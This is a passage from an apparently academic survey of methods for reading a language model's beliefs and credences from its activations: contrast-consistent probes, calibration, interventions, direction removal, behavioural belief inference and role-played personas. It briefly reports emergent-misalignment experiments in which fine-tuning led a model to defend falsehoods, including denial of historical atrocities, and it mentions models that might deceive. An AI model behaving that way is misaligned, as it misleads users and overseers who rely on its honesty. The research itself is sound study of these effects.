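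Even a probe that distinguishes true from false statements could come close to coherence without conditioning on anything. The test leaves out every x that the model disbelieves, so the second probe can usually get the right answer by reading P and ignoring x. Suppose P gets 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 for true, false and neither, and x gets 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. If the second probe repeats the numbers for P, only the third inequality fails, since 0.02 is less than 0.04. The distance from coherence is then about 0.006, which is below the median of 0.015 for cities.

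Small distances are therefore hard to interpret without a null comparison. One could shuffle the conditional outputs among the pairs and measure the distance again. If it barely changed, the outputs would be close to coherence because most of them are alike. Dies and colleagues report no such comparison for the distance. The only shuffling test in their paper concerns whether the same beliefs are unusually stable across models. They also tried two other probes, but neither provides a baseline. One came about as close to coherence as the main probe, and the other was further away.

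The labels also make the test less independent than it looks. The second probe learned from labels based on the same truth table that the inequalities assume, and correct labels are coherent. The more accurately and confidently the two probes predict the labels, the closer their outputs will be to coherence, whatever the model believes. This may be why the distance was smallest for cities, where the facts are clearest. Leaving conditionals out of the training data would make the test stricter.

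Dies and colleagues note that probabilities can be coherent within every pair of statements without being coherent overall. Suppose three statements each have a probability of ½, and no two can be true together. The probabilities of any two are coherent because they sum to 1. But the three probabilities sum to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements cannot sum to more than 1.

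Dies and colleagues describe the probe's outputs as estimates of how far the model's representations support a statement. They do not claim to have observed the model's credences, and they say that calibration does not show that these estimates are the same as a unique set of credences in the model.

Researchers could test consistency-trained probes in a similar way. They could train a probe on negation, set its scale on one group of partitions, and measure its coherence on other partitions and on conditionals. They would need to compare the result with constant outputs, shuffled outputs and the null controls described earlier, and check that the probe's outputs vary with the statement. A good result would be strong evidence against construction but weaker evidence against misidentification, because a probe for Alice's opinions could also pass if the model represented her as having coherent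 degrees of belief.

### Calibration and the model's own credence

Labels can also set the scale. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements to which it gives 0.7 are true. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups similar outputs and averages the gap between the mean output and the share of true statements in each group.

Probes can rank statements well and still be badly calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.341 for probes on medical questions. Platt scaling, which fits a new scale and constant using labelled examples, reduced the error to 0.135. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the improvement came from the labels and not from further information in the activations.

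In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on questions about future events. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting, which gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. They trained probes on its activations to predict whether each answer would prove correct. The table compares the probes' calibration error with that of the models' stated probabilities.

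| Model and questions | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the main test, the probe and the stated probability were about equally good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (0.756 and 0.758, where 0.5 is chance), but the probe was better calibrated. When the forecaster stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

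Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain a well-calibrated confidence that the model does not state. But the probe learned from labels how often different kinds of answers are right. An editor could similarly notice that only 70% of the forecasts a columnist makes with 93% confidence come true, and replace her 93% with 70%. The new number would be a better forecast but a worse description of what she believes. Likewise, if the model has a credence of 0.93 in answers that are right 70% of the time, a faithful probe should output 0.93 and therefore be badly calibrated.

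Calibration also requires very little information. Matta and colleagues point out that a constant prediction equal to a model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated. Eternis-Forecaster 8B is right about 37% of the time, so a probe that always output 0.37 would have a calibration error near zero, lower than the real probe's. The real probe is far more useful because it separates likely successes from likely failures, an ability that calibration error does not measure.

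Two further results suggest that the calibration comes partly from the probe. When Sarfati and colleagues tried several ways of combining activations from different tokens, probes that used a weighted average ranked answers about as well as probes that used covariances, but were persistently overconfident. Both kinds of probe used the same model's activations, so the model's credences cannot explain the difference. In a test on competition maths, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe had an error of 0.143, and the stated confidence had an error of 0.125 after the researchers adjusted it with labels. This comparison is fairer than the ones in the table, where only the probes had been fitted to labels for this purpose.

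Good calibration would be more surprising in a probe trained without labels than in one trained with them. If researchers set a CCS probe's scale using only partitions, and its outputs matched the frequency of true statements across the whole range, labels could not explain the match. The probe would probably be reading some well-informed estimate in the model, though not necessarily the model's own. A poor match would prove little, because the model's credences might be badly calibrated.

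Sarfati and colleagues found better evidence of a link to the model's own confidence by changing the prompt. They removed a news article or inserted a misleading one, then compared the change in a probe's output with the change in the model's stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. The correct answers stayed the same, so the probe was not simply tracking them. But it may have been responding to how strongly the articles supported an answer, which would also affect the model's stated probability.

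## Interventions on the model and comparison with its behaviour

A probe's output and a model's stated probability can rise and fall together even if the model never uses the feature the probe reads, because activations can hold information that later layers ignore. To show that a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the model's later computations or answers change. They can also compare the probe's numbers with the confidence implied by the model's decisions.

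### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the beliefs roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same under rephrasing, and extend to statements joined by words such as "and".
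- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as one would rely on a belief, to determine its output.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject, but researchers would then have no way to read its beliefs about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence of this problem in work by Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

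Training on the consistency objective can guarantee only a small part of coherence, namely that the outputs for each training pair sum to one. It can't guarantee accuracy, because wrong labellings can have the same loss as correct ones. Training one linear probe on several subjects applies the same decoder to all of them, but its direction might point towards truth in one subject and falsehood in another without increasing the loss. Herrmann and Levinstein count such a reversal as a different way of decoding, so the probe would fail on uniformity. The objective doesn't measure use at all, because the model stays fixed during training and its answers never enter the loss.

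Use is also the hardest standard to test. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are", but it isn't obvious how the output should change when they alter a belief. Accurate information about where Paris is would help a model whether its goal was to inform or to deceive, but its output would differ. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing practical questions, such as whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If moving the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood made the model recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence of use.

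### Directions that classify and directions that intervene

Schouten and Bloem distinguish two meanings of "truth direction". A classifying direction separates true statements from false ones. An intervening direction is the one along which an activation must move for the model to treat a true statement as false. The two can differ when the model represents another feature at an angle to truth.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Truth, y, is 1 or −1 and lies along (1, 0), while a second feature, w, lies along (1, 1). The activation is then

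x = y·(1, 0) + w·(1, 1) = (y + w, w)

We have to move along t = (1, 0) to change truth without changing w. A probe needs the direction n = (1, −1) to read truth whatever the value of w, because n·x = (y + w) − w = y. These directions are 45 degrees apart. If we subtract n from the activation (1, 0), which represents a true statement with w = 0, we get (0, 1), which represents a false statement with w = 1. This changes both features, so either could be the reason the model's answer changes.

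Contrast pairs contain information about both directions. If w is the same in both texts of a pair, their activations sum to 2w·(1, 1), which is perpendicular to n, and differ along t. CCS requires weights perpendicular to these sums, so it looks for n, the classifying direction. Moving activations along a CCS direction might therefore not change the model's answers as expected, even if the model does use truth.

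Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblems cannot separate the two directions. If w varies as much as y in the example, the difference version of their method gives roughly (1, −0.62), which lies between t and n. With labels, a simpler way to estimate t is to subtract the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. This works in the example as long as w is unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark found that moving activations along this difference was the most effective way to make a model classify false statements as true.

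### How truth directions respond to context

A credence should change when the model reads relevant evidence and stay the same when it reads something irrelevant. An earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), tested this on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions. A typical prompt asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, gives premises such as "December is during the winter for New York", and calls one of the answers correct or incorrect. The premises support the right answer and contradict the wrong one.

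They trained some probes on prompts without premises and others on prompts with them, then replaced the premises with unrelated facts or random letters. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The first three columns of numbers are average outputs for the proposed answer. The last two give the typical effect of an irrelevant premise as a multiple of the real premise's effect, so the ideal value is 0.

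| Probe and training prompts | Supporting premise | No premise | Contradicting premise | Random letters | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, no premises | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Logistic regression, no premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference of averages, no premises | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CCS, with premises | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
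| Logistic regression, with premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages, with premises | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Logistic regression and the difference of averages use labels. When its training prompts had no premises, CCS responded much more weakly than either, and its accuracy was 71%, compared with 93% for logistic regression. With premises in the training prompts, its accuracy was 91%, close to the supervised probes' 96%. The output of a CCS probe trained without premises at another layer moved in the wrong direction, falling to 0.45 after supporting premises and rising to 0.55 after contradicting ones.

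All the probes reacted to irrelevant text. A line of random letters changed the output of CCS trained without premises about as much as a real premise did. It seems more likely that the probes also pick up other changes in the text than that the model's credences are at fault, because random letters give no reason to revise a view about daylight in New York.

Results on SNLI, whose premises describe pictures the model has not seen, give a further reason to doubt that the probe finds credences. CCS trained with premises gave statements that followed from a description an average of 0.87 when the prompt called the description correct and 0.82 when the prompt called it incorrect. For statements that contradicted the description, the averages were 0.12 and 0.20. The model has no other evidence about the picture, so it should be much less confident that children are wet after reading that "Four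 children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description. The probe seems to respond mainly to whether the statement fits the description. On EntailmentBank, calling the supporting premises incorrect lowered the probe's average from 0.86 to 0.56, which is much closer to how a credence should behave.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of affirmed premises towards falsehood in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, then measured where the answer fell along the same direction. Answers that the premises supported moved towards falsehood, by about ten percentage points at most, while answers that the premises contradicted moved towards truth. This suggests that the model uses something along these directions when it relates the sentences, because simply copying the change from the premise to the answer would have moved both kinds of answer the same way.

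The experiment tested logistic regression, the difference of averages and a variant of CCS, but not CCS itself. The variant looks for a plane in which the two activations of each pair are mirror images. This variant and the difference of averages both had larger effects than logistic regression. The experiment measured the outcome with another probe, so it shows influence on a later representation but not how much that representation affects what the model writes.

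### Removing a direction from the activations

Researchers can also test a direction by removing it, which means setting every activation's component along it to zero. Roger's two results with this method, mentioned earlier, seem to conflict. Removing the direction found by CCS barely affected the next probe, but removing the direction between the average activations of true and false statements left later probes no more accurate than chance.

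*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation stores truth twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can read the second number. But the difference between the average activations for true and false statements points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so a new probe has nothing to read.

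Removing the difference between the average activations for true and false statements makes those averages equal, so every linear probe must give both groups the same average score. This usually defeats linear classifiers on any kind of data, although outliers can create exceptions. Roger's second result may therefore be due more to linear algebra than to anything specific to language models. Roger also removed the direction only from the activations that the probes received, so the experiment could not show whether the model's behaviour depended on that direction.

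Jiang removed directions while the models were running, using mostly small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. Researchers often take a large drop in performance after removal as evidence that the model needed the information, and no drop as evidence that it did not. Both conclusions depend on the information being gone. Jiang checked this by fitting a new probe after removing the first one's direction, and in 58 of 60 trained networks the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's.

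Both the large and the small performance drops were therefore misleading. On a task that required tracking nested brackets, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. On two other tasks, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that the networks hardly depended on the information.

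To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction, stopping when no linear probe beat chance or after 100 directions. On the two tasks with small drops, this reduced the networks' advantage over guessing by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. This comparison is needed because removing many directions can harm a network whatever they represent. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions out of 128 reduced one network's advantage by 59%.

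Even this method can miss information that a network uses. In one run, removing 23 directions reduced linear probes to chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have used the information in a nonlinear form.

The same problems would affect a test of CCS, although Jiang did not study truth. Roger found 20 accurate perpendicular probes, so removing one CCS direction would probably leave most of the information about truth available. Unchanged answers would therefore not show that the model doesn't use that information. Removing many directions could remove too much, because some of them may also carry sentiment, common opinion or anything else that correlates with truth in the dataset. A large drop in accuracy would show that the model's answers depended on something in those directions, but that might not be its credence.

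### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a language model's beliefs, but the behavioural approach is more promising with newer models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

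For each case, one question asked for a numerical probability and two asked for ratings of likelihood. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the inferred belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision, their model is

logit P(yes) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). A higher z makes "yes" more likely, and each decision question has its own α and β. The scale of z comes from the stated probability, which must equal z on average.

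For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some responses predicted the others well. Concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction ranks correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for chance. No single number could predict the responses if they had little to do with one another. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. The less capable models were much harder to predict.

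In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined, counting only improvement over chance. For example, if all the other responses together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would have to give more than 0.86. Asking a capable model for its credence therefore seems to work much better than one might fear, at least when the model has no reason to mislead.

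### Checking a probe against behaviour

Researchers could check a CCS probe against an estimate inferred from the model's behaviour, because that estimate doesn't use activations at any stage. They could infer z from the model's decisions about each patient and compare it with the probe's output for "this patient has kidney disease". The most informative patients would be those the model is wrong about. If its decisions imply a credence of 0.8 that a healthy patient has the disease, a probe for its credence should also output 0.8, while a probe for the truth should output close to 0.

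The comparison could also detect a wrong scale, which the consistency term cannot. A linear probe's score before the sigmoid is the logit of its output, so plotting this score against logit(z) should give a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A probe whose scale is three times too large would give a slope of 3 and turn a credence of 0.7 into 0.93.

Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z using the model's stated probabilities, so it is not fully independent of them. Bets offer another way to estimate credences. A bet that gains r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1). A model that accepts when r = 4 but declines when r = 2 acts as if its credence lies between 20% and 33%, assuming it maximises expected points. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely, had betting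 thresholds close to those the instructions implied, while weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities.

The probed activations and the decisions also have to come from the same context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An activation recorded before the model reasons may therefore encode a different credence from the one behind its final decision. Outside researchers would have to make the comparison on models with public weights, such as GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2, because they can't access GPT-5.6 Terra's activations.

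### Role-played and trained-in beliefs

When a model plays a character, what it says may differ from what it believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used supervised truth probes to study 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each persona, they wrote false statements the persona would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

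They compared several ways of changing a model. One was to fine-tune it on 300 answers in character. Another, Open Character Training, also trains the model on a description of the character's worldview and on its reflections about itself. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

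| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended when challenged (%) | Used in later reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The first two rows cover false statements that the personas would have believed. For emergent misalignment, the probe shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, while the behavioural results cover a wider range of falsehoods.

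The model trained on answers in character spoke convincingly as the persona but usually abandoned its false claims when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The small probe shift fits this behaviour and suggests that the probe was not simply detecting what the model would say. But the size of the probe shift does not always match how often the model defends false claims. Open Character Training made the model defend them slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but produced less than half the probe shift.

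The probe score was also related to the model's behaviour on individual statements. The model defended about 7% of the persona's claims when the score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether the model defended a claim.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. This is a serious possibility because the persona's beliefs sound plausible, unlike many ordinary falsehoods. Training can also change the direction that represents truth in the model, so they fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models. The choice of probe affected one conclusion. After Open Character Training, the new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the persona would have rejected,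 but the original probe did not confirm the drop. The model did deny such truths more often, which supports the new probes in this case.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe and a model's answers can agree about a change in general but disagree about the details. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that described invented companies and people as real. They then tested whether the models still distinguished other real things from made-up ones, using truth probes and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

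Training Qwen3-14B in the usual way, after it had learned to act as an assistant, reduced the gap between real and made-up things from 87 to 31 percentage points in its answers and from 30 to 10 points in the probes. A gentler method, which trained the adjustment on an earlier version of the model, did less damage by both measures. But in the answers, made-up things became more believable, while in the probes the main change was that real things became less believable, with their average falling from 76% to 60%.

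The difference matters if we want to know what the model believes about a particular company. One possible explanation is that training changed the constant in the probe's scale, which would shift all its outputs and make a rise in one group look like a fall in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise found that chat formatting changed the overall level of their probe scores, so they compared differences between scores instead.

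### Whose belief has the probe found?

A probe that tracks a character's view could pass both the intervention test and the comparison with behaviour. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, changing the model's representation of Alice's opinion would probably change the model's answer. A belief inferred from the model's answers would match Alice's opinion.

A better test would change the feature and then compare what the model writes for several speakers. If the feature represents only Alice's opinion, the change should affect what the model predicts Alice will say, but not its own advice on a practical question that doesn't involve Alice but depends on the same fact. Changing the model's credence should affect that advice and the lies of a character who knows the truth. A feature that passed this test could still represent what most people believe, because a model might use common opinion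 when writing for almost any speaker.

It is also unclear what would count as the model's own belief. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model's beliefs from those of one instance of it in a particular conversation, and mention personas as a further possibility. If a model always writes as some character, including the helpful assistant, the assistant's view may be the closest thing the model has to a view of its own. Interventions could show which of the model's answers depend on that view, but researchers would still have to decide whether to call it the model's credence.
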